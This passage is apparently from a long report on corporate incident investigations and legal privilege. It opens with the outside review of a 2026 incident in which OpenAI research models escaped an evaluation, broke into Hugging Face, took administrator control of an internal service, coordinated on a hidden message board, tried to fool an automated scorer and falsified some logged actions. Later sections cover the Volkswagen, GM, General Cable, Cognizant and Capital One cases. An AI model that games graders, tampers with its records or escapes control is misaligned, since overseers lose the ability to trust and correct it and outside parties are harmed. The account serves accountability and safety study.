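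The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), names its three investigators. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

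OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of model runs, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board where the models had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them it had blocked its own researchers' access to it too.

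At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they got 1,196, selected by a simple search for runs that had used the main message board. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" with the fuller data, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). If OpenAI had not invited them back, the same three respected investigators would have put their names to a different and probably worse account.

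OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work but could remove any other non-public information. It limited word-for-word quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some context about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. METR stated on its first page that, apart from the gaps it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The marked gaps let readers see roughly where information is missing.

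OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this worry had affected its "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's review would address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI drew on METR's work when it wrote its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The two documents came out together, so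 readers could easily mistake METR's for an audit of OpenAI's.

### What the second reading added

The outside review changed the account of what the models were trying to do. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they had tried to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's account.

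The two documents also seem to conflict on whether tampering by models affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that no attempt at tampering it had observed affected the logs "our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found that models had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case it found was a small, obvious test. OpenAI's sentence comes from a passage about cheating in training, so the two may be describing different runs or different logs, but neither document explains the discrepancy.

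The transcripts are the main evidence of what happened, but the models under investigation had altered a few of them, which affects how far anyone can rely on that evidence. METR thought larger tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and it listed as a limitation that Sol may have misled it.

Some of the account can be checked against evidence from outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face kept its own records. By comparing stolen credentials and other traces, the two companies established on 20 July that they were investigating the same event. METR also found that the transcripts were consistent with Hugging Face's statement of when it had shut the models out. Nobody outside OpenAI has comparable records of the decisions made inside it.

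### Who saw the warnings

OpenAI mentions warning signs from late May in its account of training runs, and the first recorded choice about whether to stop an evaluation came a month later. This differs slightly from the common summary, in which staff saw the signs in late May and let the evaluation continue.

| When | What OpenAI has disclosed | Who decided, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | "An internal team" saw a model using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No name, and nothing on whether the team told anyone or considered stopping the runs |
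| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation and its message board; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | A role but no name, and no reason |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations | No name; METR wrote only that OpenAI "gave approval" |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Responders had recognised the message board on 27 June, before the evaluations resumed, yet OpenAI wrote that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of the response in early July. Outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff never passed the information on or whether they did and somebody overlooked it.

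Someone presumably received and accepted that advice, but OpenAI has not identified that person, even by job title. It has promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. This suggests those rights were unclear at the time, though OpenAI does not say so directly.

OpenAI was more open about fault in its blog post than in its technical report. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post states that the same signals "should have triggered" one, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings "contributed to this incident". A plaintiff's lawyer would quote the blog post, because it comes close to conceding a mistake rather than just a missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) went further than either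 document, reporting that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

The technical report ends with a table of events from April to July, most of them timed to the minute. The table omits the late-May observation, the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. It gives the minute when a model created an administrator account, but not the day when an employee first saw the message board. OpenAI called it a table of technical events, so the omissions may only reflect a choice of format.

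METR could not fill these gaps. OpenAI had set the review period to start on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day. The reason was sensible, but the start date excluded the earliest known warning. The advice of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the seven questions concerned human decisions, and METR's chronology goes from 26 June to 4 July without mentioning the alert. METR saw only one transcript from before the July repair and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical step.

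OpenAI could have given the roles of the people involved and the reasons for their decisions without naming anyone. For example, it could have said whether the on-call staff thought the activity was harmless, thought it was contained, or had no authority to stop a run. There is a reasonable case for leaving names out. Software engineers often write incident reports without blame so that colleagues will be open about their mistakes, and courts accept a similar argument for privilege. Publishing the name of a junior employee who made a bad call at night would also do little for safety. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing its internal process, so it may have a fuller account by now.

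Much of the evidence probably still exists. The July repair cleared the message board, but OpenAI wrote that it had preserved the old service's storage, and its table gives exact times for several messages sent before the repair. The alert of 27 June, the responders' notes and the approval to restart should also have left traces in company systems. Like Larkfield's test logs, these would be ordinary business records, which privilege does not cover.

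### The argument over "rogue" agents

Several critics object to discussing the breach as the model's failure rather than the company's. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that such words make a management failure look like the independent act of a machine. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened some of the controls and restarted the evaluations. An investigator who begins by asking why the model misbehaved therefore risks "building the company's defense for it". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar complaint in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, calling the framing "convenient" for a company that had neglected basic engineering practice.

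OpenAI's own findings give this argument some support. It already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It explained that its monitoring had historically focused on internal coding work rather than research, but it did not say who had decided that or whether anyone had objected.

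Nguyen and colleagues also set out a sequence of human decisions, which is more than either official document offers, but they overstate parts of it. They write that OpenAI "took no shutdown action" after the late-May observation, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the team did. Their entry for 27 June cites 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. METR counted those on a board that the models set up on 8 July, so the staff who advised against stopping the evaluation in June could not have seen them. Their count of 64 days runs to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last leftover copy of the research model, although OpenAI had begun stopping the evaluations on 19 July.

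OpenAI has partly conceded the point about human failings by blaming its response process as well as the models, and by calling the models' behaviour "misaligned" rather than "rogue". Studying the models is still worthwhile, since a company that fixes its escalation rules without learning why its models broke out will probably face the problem again. But although outsiders have examined the models, nobody independent has published an examination of OpenAI's decisions.

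Jackson and Ford criticized the review itself. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and had to rely on OpenAI's own model so heavily that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Jackson and Ford accept that OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the limits, and credit it for inviting outsiders at all. Cotra herself wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering for this, and the same concern underlies several proposals for independent investigators.

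METR had already answered some of this in the review. It thought that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, that the return visits had greatly improved the work, and that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". Readers had a similar exchange on the forum LessWrong, below a copy of the review titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One compared the review to the inquiry into Altman, which they considered more or less a cover-up, and another replied that OpenAI had let the investigators back in twice. The comparison seems unfair to METR. WilmerHale's questions and evidence in the Altman inquiry are still unknown, while METR published its questions, described its data and discussed its own weaknesses at length. But neither investigation produced a public account of who at OpenAI had decided what.

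### What the lawyers did

OpenAI's technical report mentions lawyers in one sentence, which describes outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike" as key partners in the response. No published source on the incident states that lawyers directed the investigation or that OpenAI has claimed privilege over any part of it.

Still, the wording leaves OpenAI room to make such a claim. Legal privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer give legal advice, so companies often hire forensic firms through counsel after a data breach, with mixed success in court. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI wrote that it had itself "engaged" CrowdStrike to validate findings and suggest improvements. That sounds like ordinary business, and a judge would want to know which description was accurate.

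The answer could matter for the decision of 27 June. The alert and any messages from that day would stay available whatever the judge decided. But if OpenAI's lawyers later interviewed the on-call staff about their reasons, the lawyers' notes would be as hard to obtain as WilmerHale's. A regulator could ask the staff the same questions months later, when their memories would be less fresh.

METR's material looks easier to obtain. METR described an agreement with OpenAI and mentioned no role for counsel, so its private drafts, which contain fuller quotations, are probably not privileged. But publishing the technical report probably did not waive privilege over any legal advice, because the report discloses facts and engineering plans, much like the findings FirstEnergy gave its auditors.

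### Letters and subpoenas

The two reports did not satisfy Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. On 9 September he wrote to Altman to open an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quote his view that Americans "deserve to know the details". *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. The decision to continue testing is the least documented in the published record.

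Other senators besides Hawley also questioned OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* attributes the letters to members of a subcommittee of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate requests from Republicans and Democrats. The answers to such letters are limited as evidence because the company writes them, usually with its lawyers' help. A subpoena for the incident responders' notes would produce records written before anyone knew the outcome.

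Other agencies have used stronger tools. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

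Nguyen and colleagues listed the state inquiries as of 3 November. California's attorney general had served an investigative subpoena, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida were also pursuing OpenAI. The list also includes a coalition of state attorneys general, but the cited document is a letter about federal AI regulation, so it may not be a demand for records. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that nearly everything known about the incident still came from four sources: the two reports, a post by Hugging Face and a conference talk by OpenAI's researchers. So whatever OpenAI had told the Senate or the agencies by then, little of it was public. They took an NBC News report about a German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked as another sign that the public record was incomplete.

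Investigators can also question people, and three potential witnesses no longer work at OpenAI. In early October the company fired safety staff members Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. They allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

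Nguyen and colleagues treat the firings as telling, but the reason for them is disputed and the public evidence does not settle it. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the firings could make remaining staff more careful about what they share with the next outside reviewer. METR worked mainly from the transcripts and the message board but needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how those datasets were assembled.

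### Evidence that METR read but could not publish

In November 2026 METR published a review of another company, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

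The obstacle here was commercial and security confidentiality, not privilege. The concern is serious, because publishing how to speed up AI development could make the world less safe. But the redactions cover a point that matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. METR's evidence concerned what was already happening, but outsiders cannot see the part that would be most useful for checking Anthropic's distinction.

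They do have METR's opinion, and METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In a separate review, it said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Nobody in a comparable position read WilmerHale's evidence and then gave the public their assessment of it.

Confidentiality is also weaker protection than privilege. US courts routinely order companies to produce trade secrets while restricting who may read them, and a regulator can usually examine such material without publishing it. A valid privilege claim lets a company withhold a document even from the regulator. If the redacted evidence is relevant to the FTC's consumer protection inquiry, the agency can demand it from Anthropic, and the risk of helping competitors would be a reason to seal it, not to withhold it.

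## How Volkswagen, General Motors and General Cable reported to the authorities

Companies also give their findings to the authorities voluntarily, usually in the hope of a milder penalty. How they do it affects what anyone else can check later. Volkswagen's lawyers presented their evidence to US prosecutors, but Volkswagen published no report. General Motors' lawyers wrote a long report that ended up on a government website. General Cable's lawyers told the SEC what witnesses had said without handing over their notes.

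### Volkswagen's promised report

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen said that about eleven million vehicles worldwide showed discrepancies between their test results and their emissions on the road. It hired the US law firm Jones Day that month, and *37 Litigation*, a note in Volkswagen's 2015 annual report, called the firm's work an official external investigation. But Jones Day was also hired to give Volkswagen legal advice and represent it before US law enforcement, according to *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (2018), a press release from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

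Volkswagen first planned to release results at its shareholder meeting in April 2016, according to a Green Car Reports article from the time. By then, about 50 employees had talked under a company amnesty. Privilege is evidently not the only way to get frank answers. An amnesty may work better because it protects the employee, while privilege belongs to the company.

In April 2016 Volkswagen changed its mind about disclosing interim results of its inquiry, saying that this would present "unacceptable risks". According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *VW Says Jones Day Report Won't Be Made Public*, it based the decision on the assessment of its US law firms. This was a fairly ordinary position for a company under criminal investigation. According to Volkswagen's statement, carried by Automotive World, the inquiry had by then submitted about 65 million documents for electronic review, passed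 more than 10 million of them to lawyers and held around 450 interviews. Jones Day expected to finish by the end of the year.

In early 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty, agreed to a 29-page statement of facts and settled with the US Department of Justice (DOJ) for $4.3 billion. DW's *Dieselgate probe findings under wraps* (2017) reports that Volkswagen's chairman, Hans Dieter Pötsch, told the shareholder meeting on 10 May that "there is no written concluding report by Jones Day" and that there never would be. He also said that Volkswagen could not publish one "for legal reasons", which fits awkwardly with his statement that no report existed.

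Volkswagen said the settlement stopped it from publishing separate findings, according to The Irish Times' *VW rejects calls to publish dieselgate investigation findings*. It may have meant that it could not publicly contradict the agreed facts, which US plea agreements commonly forbid. Louise Ellman, who had led a British parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, was not persuaded. In Bodyshop Magazine's *VW keeps quiet on Dieselgate*, she said that Volkswagen had promised "very clearly" to publish the report, and that it was not credible to say there wasn't one.

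Pötsch referred shareholders to the statement of facts instead. According to the Associated Press, he said that Jones Day's findings were included in the guilty plea. But Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, a chapter of its 2017 annual report, describes the statement as a summary of the allegations that the DOJ considered relevant to the settlement, drawn only "in part" from Jones Day's findings. Shareholders wanted to know which executives had known about the software, and when. A statement written for a plea need not answer that, because prosecutors need only enough facts to support their charges.

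In the same chapter, Volkswagen wrote that employees below the management board had decided on the software in late 2006, and that no member of the board knew of it then or for many years afterwards. Readers could not compare this account with the results of 450 interviews. Volkswagen did disclose some legal advice. It said that in the summer of 2015 its managers had thought the costs would be controllable, partly because a US law firm had advised that similar cases had ended amicably. That advice helps Volkswagen defend itself against investors who are suing it for not warning them sooner.

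### The search of Jones Day's Munich office

Jones Day had extensive written records of its inquiry, even though there was no final report. On 15 March 2017, prosecutors investigating 3.0-litre diesel engines made by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, searched the firm's Munich office and secured numerous files and a large amount of electronic data containing results of the inquiry. Audi had not hired Jones Day, but Volkswagen wrote in its annual report that the firm had comprehensively investigated those engines too.

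Volkswagen called the raid "unacceptable in every way", according to Gardner Business Media's *Court Blocks Use of VW Diesel Evidence Seized in Law Office Raid*. Volkswagen, Jones Day and three of the firm's lawyers filed five complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2017 the court temporarily blocked the use of the files, but on 6 July 2018 it announced that it had refused to admit any of the complaints for decision.

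German criminal procedure restricts the seizure of a lawyer's files, but the lower courts had read this as protecting only the relationship between a lawyer and the person accused in the particular investigation. The Munich prosecutors were investigating Audi's engines, and Volkswagen was not accused in that case. Volkswagen had feared charges when it hired Jones Day, but the courts did not think that was enough. Prosecutors in Braunschweig were investigating Volkswagen, but over a different engine, which the courts treated as a separate matter. Volkswagen could not rely on Audi's position either, because a parent company's relationship with its lawyers does not automatically cover a subsidiary.

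The Federal Constitutional Court found none of this unconstitutional. It accepted that examining the files interfered with Volkswagen's right to control its own information, but held that the law justified the interference. The court reasoned that if the protection covered every client, people could deliberately move evidence to a lawyer's office or hand it over selectively. Jones Day's own complaints failed because the firm, a partnership under Ohio law, could not show that it was managed mainly from Germany or elsewhere in the European Union, and so had no German fundamental rights to assert.

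German prosecutors could therefore examine material that US courts, following *Upjohn*, usually protect. The result might have been different if the Munich prosecutors had been investigating Volkswagen itself. The decision did not make the files public, but DW's *VW loses bid to block investigators* noted that information from them might come out in later criminal proceedings, where shareholders and car owners could use it.

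### The six million documents held by the US government

Lawrence Kalbers, a professor at Loyola Marymount University, suspected that the DOJ had given Volkswagen a "sweetheart deal". He used the Freedom of Information Act to request the factual evidence that Jones Day had presented. The DOJ listed 281 documents that the firm had formally presented. After the trial judge ordered a wider search, the DOJ found that Jones Day had supplied nearly six million documents in response to a subpoena from a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides in secret whether to bring federal charges. The DOJ estimated that its staff had tagged between 720,000 and 1.3 million of these during the investigation.

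A special master, appointed because there were so many documents, recommended releasing them, and the trial judge agreed. On 30 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision. Judge Ryan Nelson (2026), in *Kalbers v. Volkswagen AG*, reasoned that the government had the documents only because of the grand jury, and that anyone reading them could work out which people, periods and subjects it had been investigating. Only four documents lacked a grand jury label, and he sent those back to the trial judge. JD Supra's *FOIA Exemption 3 applied to documents protected by Rule 6(e)* describes the ruling as a split with the Second Circuit, so a request in New York might have a better chance.

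Kalbers lost because of grand jury secrecy, not privilege. Many of the documents are presumably ordinary business records, and Nelson recognised an exception for pre-existing documents sought from an independent source. A litigant suing Volkswagen can still ask the company for its own emails. Prosecutors were able to compare Jones Day's account with the underlying records, but Kalbers cannot find out how thoroughly they did so.

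### The report General Motors published

General Motors (GM) did have a written report. In February 2014 it announced the first of many recalls over a faulty ignition switch, which could shut off the engine of a moving car and disable its airbags. GM hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In 70 days his team collected more than 41 million documents and held over 350 interviews with 230 witnesses.

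Valukas presented a 315-page report to the board on 29 May 2014. Every page carried a notice claiming privilege, but GM gave copies to Congress, the DOJ and the road-safety regulator. The regulator published the report with personal details removed.

People suing GM also wanted the interview records. Nobody had recorded or transcribed the interviews, so the records consisted of the lawyers' notes, the summaries they wrote after each interview, and formal memoranda. The plaintiffs argued that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had promised Congress "everything and anything that is related to safety", and that the report ended in business recommendations rather than legal advice.

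Judge Jesse Furman rejected both arguments on 15 January 2015 in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. He reasoned that Barra had promised to share facts, not the confidential conversations in which lawyers gathered them. On the second argument, he followed Kavanaugh's reasoning in the KBR case. GM wanted to reassure the public, among other things, but it was also under criminal investigation and wanted legal advice about that.

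The remaining question was waiver, which Federal Rule of Evidence 502 governs. When a company intentionally discloses privileged material to a federal agency, it normally loses protection only for that material. The waiver extends to undisclosed material if both concern the same subject and "ought in fairness" to be considered together. Furman saw no unfairness because GM had not used the report to gain an advantage in court and had agreed to produce every GM document that Valukas cited, including privileged ones.

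With a written report, the plaintiffs could read a conclusion, look up the document behind it and question the witness under oath. Furman ordered GM to name everyone the lawyers had interviewed but not named in the report. He also left the plaintiffs free to request particular notes later if a witness died or refused to testify. But they could not check the report's account of an interview against the lawyers' notes, and in August 2015 Furman largely granted GM's request to limit their questioning of Valukas.

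GM published its report and was allowed to withhold its interview notes. This weakens one argument for avoiding written reports, which is that a company that publishes one will also have to hand over its notes. But the ruling came from one trial judge and depended on how GM had behaved in the litigation up to that point.

Valukas also reported that a number of GM employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. His team did not trace this belief to an actual instruction from a lawyer, but the belief still left gaps in the record years before anyone hired Jenner & Block. The rules against deleting evidence offered no remedy because the notes had never existed, and even a thorough investigator had to rely on what people remembered.

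### General Cable's "oral downloads"

In late 2012 General Cable hired the law firm Morgan Lewis & Bockius to advise it on accounting errors at its Brazilian subsidiary, which had overstated its inventory. The firm interviewed 38 witnesses. It told the SEC about its inquiry that November and gave the agency a 28-page slide presentation in April 2013. On 29 October 2013 its lawyers met SEC staff and gave them what lawyers call an "oral download", a spoken account of what 12 of the witnesses had said.

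General Cable paid a $6.5 million penalty. The SEC then sued two former executives of its Latin American business, Mathias Sandoval Herrera and Maria Cidre, accusing them of hiding the errors from head office. In that case, *SEC v. Herrera*, the two executives asked for Morgan Lewis's interview notes and memoranda. The firm replied that it had never given them to the SEC.

Magistrate Judge Jonathan Goodman addressed this on 5 December in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Defendants' Motion to Compel Production from Non-Party Law Firm* (2017). Work-product protection is meant to keep a lawyer's preparation from the other side, so he first asked who had received the material. The SEC was General Cable's adversary because it was investigating the company and later penalised it, and Morgan Lewis did not claim that the SEC and General Cable had a common interest.

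Goodman then asked whether the SEC had received the notes. It had no copy, but he thought the oral summaries were the "functional equivalent" of one. He saw "little or no substantive distinction" between handing over notes and reading or summarising their substance aloud. Morgan Lewis conceded that it had conveyed the substance of the 12 interviews, so it could not argue that its summaries had been vague.

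Goodman limited the waiver to those 12 witnesses. The slides did not extend it, because they listed the interviewees' names but not what the interviewees had told the lawyers. Morgan Lewis had also given Deloitte, General Cable's auditor, material from all its interviews, and a Morgan Lewis lawyer had read notes and memoranda aloud. Goodman ruled that this did not waive protection, following the majority of courts in treating an auditor as the company's ally for this purpose.

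Herrera and Cidre also claimed a substantial need for the remaining notes, since many witnesses were in Brazil and their memories had faded. Goodman rejected the claim, partly because they already had more than 400,000 documents General Cable had given the SEC. The parties later resolved a dispute over how much Morgan Lewis had to produce, which made an appeal unlikely, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Finds "Oral Downloads" to SEC Waived Attorney Work Product Protection*. The order is therefore influential but does not bind other courts.

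### A broader waiver in the Cognizant case

A judge in New Jersey went further in a case involving the technology company Cognizant. The company hired the law firm DLA Piper to investigate suspected bribery in India and reported the matter to the authorities in 2016. Prosecutors charged Cognizant's former president, Gordon Coburn, and its former chief legal officer, Steven Schwartz, with conspiring to pay a $2 million bribe for an office permit. They declined to prosecute the company because it had cooperated extensively, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. As part of that cooperation, DLA Piper had given the DOJ detailed accounts of 42 interviews with 19 employees, including Coburn and Schwartz.

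The two men wanted the records behind those accounts. Judge Kevin McNulty (2022), in *United States v. Coburn*, held that Cognizant had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for three kinds of material:

- all notes, memoranda and other records of the interviews that its lawyers had summarised for the DOJ, "whether orally or in writing";
- any documents or messages whose contents those summaries had directly conveyed;
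- any documents or messages that the lawyers had reviewed and that formed any part of the basis for a presentation to the DOJ.

The third category is the most far-reaching because it can include material that no prosecutor saw. But McNulty did not accept the defendants' argument that Cognizant had waived protection for its whole investigation.

McNulty and Furman applied the same federal rule but reached very different results, probably mainly because the companies had disclosed different things. GM gave the government conclusions with citations and kept the interview records to itself, whereas Cognizant's lawyers recounted the interviews in detail. McNulty also had to follow a 1991 decision by the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind New Jersey's federal courts. That decision held that Westinghouse had waived both protections by giving the DOJ and the SEC findings from an internal investigation.

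McNulty also ruled that Cognizant's retention policies were not privileged, although legal advice about them was, and he ordered the company to produce the policies with their dates. An outsider can use such a policy to work out which records should still have existed when the trouble began.

Cognizant did not give in easily. It produced interview summaries with the parts it had not told the DOJ blacked out, and the court rejected this on 27 April 2022, as King & Spalding's *Cognizant Technology's Privilege Waiver* recounts. In October 2024 Cognizant (2024) was still writing to the court to protect its privilege before trial. (Its letter dates McNulty's opinion to 24 January 2022, although a published copy bears the date 1 February.)

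The trial never took place, so no jury compared the interview records with the witnesses' testimony. A presidential order had paused enforcement of the foreign-bribery law, and a different judge dismissed the case at the government's request on 3 April 2025, according to the case summary *United States v. Coburn* (Abufarha, 2025).

### When speaking protects the notes

Lawyers have practical reasons to brief officials orally instead of in writing. As in OpenAI's inquiry, speaking avoids creating a document that a later opponent could request. The speaker can also leave out the lawyer's own views and adjust the account in response to questions. The company can say afterwards that it never handed over its notes, and it may still earn credit with prosecutors for cooperating.

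But officials usually write down what they hear. Goodman relied on *SEC v. Vitesse Semiconductor* (2011), in which a company had given the SEC oral summaries of interview notes. The judge in that case read the SEC's notes of those summaries and concluded that the company had "effectively produced" the originals. The lawyers giving an oral report may take notes too, and Goodman ordered Morgan Lewis to file any that showed what it had told the SEC or the DOJ, so that he could read them in private. An oral report to an agency can therefore create two written records, made at the time by people on opposite sides. Both record a lawyer's version of what a witness said, so neither is as good as a transcript, but they are much better than a director's memory two years later.

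Waiver also depends on how much the lawyers disclose. Morgan Lewis cited a 2015 case, *B.M.I. Interior Yacht Refinishing v. M/Y Claire*, in which a captain had told someone about an inspector's report prepared for a lawyer. The court found no waiver, partly because nobody could remember which parts of the report he had disclosed. Goodman thought the case irrelevant because Morgan Lewis admitted giving the substance of 12 interviews. Still, under the 2015 court's reasoning, a company benefits from leaving no record of what it disclosed, because an opponent who cannot show what was said will struggle to prove waiver.

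GM's lawyers took a middle course by making what they called "hypothetical proffers", in which they told prosecutors what certain witnesses might say if the DOJ spoke to them. GM described this as typical practice in New York, and Valukas stated under oath that the proffers were not complete or word-for-word accounts. The plaintiffs did not argue that GM had waived privilege by making the proffers, so Furman never decided whether it had. Another court might see little difference between a hypothetical account and a real one if the details match.

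These rulings give lawyers a reason to be vague with the government, even though regulators need detail. Dechert worried about the effect on companies that share findings in the hope of lenient treatment. If those companies share less, agencies will have to do more of the interviewing themselves. But the government that accused Herrera and Coburn had heard detailed accounts of the interviews, and they had not. Their claim seems stronger, at least where the company chose to disclose and benefited from it. Cognizant's lawyers also described 42 interviews to the government more than two decades after the Westinghouse decision, which suggests that fear of waiver does not always stop companies from cooperating.

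Larkfield, the imaginary AI company, would face the same choice after the attack on the hospital. If its law firm told the FTC what each engineer had said about the failed test, the hospital could ask for the firm's interview notes, and a judge who agreed with Goodman would probably order Larkfield to produce them. If the firm said only that some engineers had objected, the notes would probably stay protected. If the firm spoke only to Larkfield's directors, as WilmerHale did when it briefed OpenAI's committee, it would be speaking to its own client, so it would waive no protection and nobody from the other side would be there to take notes.

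## Lawyer-run data-breach investigations at Capital One and elsewhere

Lawyers can find out what a manager knew by interviewing people, but most of the evidence of a data breach is in computer systems, and few lawyers can interpret it. The company needs forensic specialists to work out how the intruders got in, what they took and whether they are still there. It also needs the specialists' findings to repair its systems, so it is hard to argue that they were really working for the lawyers.

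US companies routinely make that argument. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites an industry guide reporting that lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018. CrowdStrike, which later worked on the Hugging Face breach, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

### How a forensic report comes under privilege

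The arrangement relies on *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals court decision about an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's tax affairs. Privilege can cover an accountant who acts much like a translator, but not if the client wants the accountant's own advice. Work-product protection can also cover a consultant's documents.

After a breach, the company hires an outside law firm, which brings in a forensic firm. All three usually sign a contract under which the forensic firm works at the lawyers' direction. The forensic firm sends its findings to the law firm, which decides who else may see them. Some law firms also pay the forensic firm and bill the client afterwards.

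Some companies run a two-track investigation after a breach, in which one team writes an ordinary report for the business and another informs the lawyers. They do this to try to answer an objection to privilege, which is that any company would want to know how hackers got in, even if nobody could sue it. The retailer Target ran a two-track investigation after a breach in 2013. It gave the people suing it the results of the ordinary investigation, and in 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let it withhold most of the lawyers' one. But Target needed an ordinary investigation anyway, because the payment card companies required an independent one.

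### Capital One's report

To prepare for a possible breach, the bank Capital One signed a master agreement with Mandiant, a leading forensic firm, in November 2015 and a further work order in January 2019. Mandiant was to respond quickly to any incident, analyse it and write a final report. ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action* reports that the prepaid retainer covered 285 hours of work and that Capital One recorded it as a "business critical" expense.

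In July 2019 Capital One confirmed that someone had stolen personal data belonging to about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July. Four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. Mandiant would provide the same services as before on the same payment terms, but "as directed by counsel", and would deliver its report to Debevoise.

Mandiant finished the report on 4 September. It went from Debevoise to Capital One's legal department and board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Capital One paid for the work from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget. It relabelled the costs as "Legal" that December, according to Willkie (2020).

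Customers sued and asked for the report, which Capital One withheld as work product. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it, and Judge Anthony Trenga (2020) upheld the order on 25 June in *In re Capital One*. When a document has both legal and business uses, courts in the Fourth Circuit look for the "driving force" behind it. Trenga applied a test with two conditions:

- litigation must have been a real likelihood, not merely a possibility, when the document was created;
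- without the litigation, nobody would have created the document in essentially the same form.

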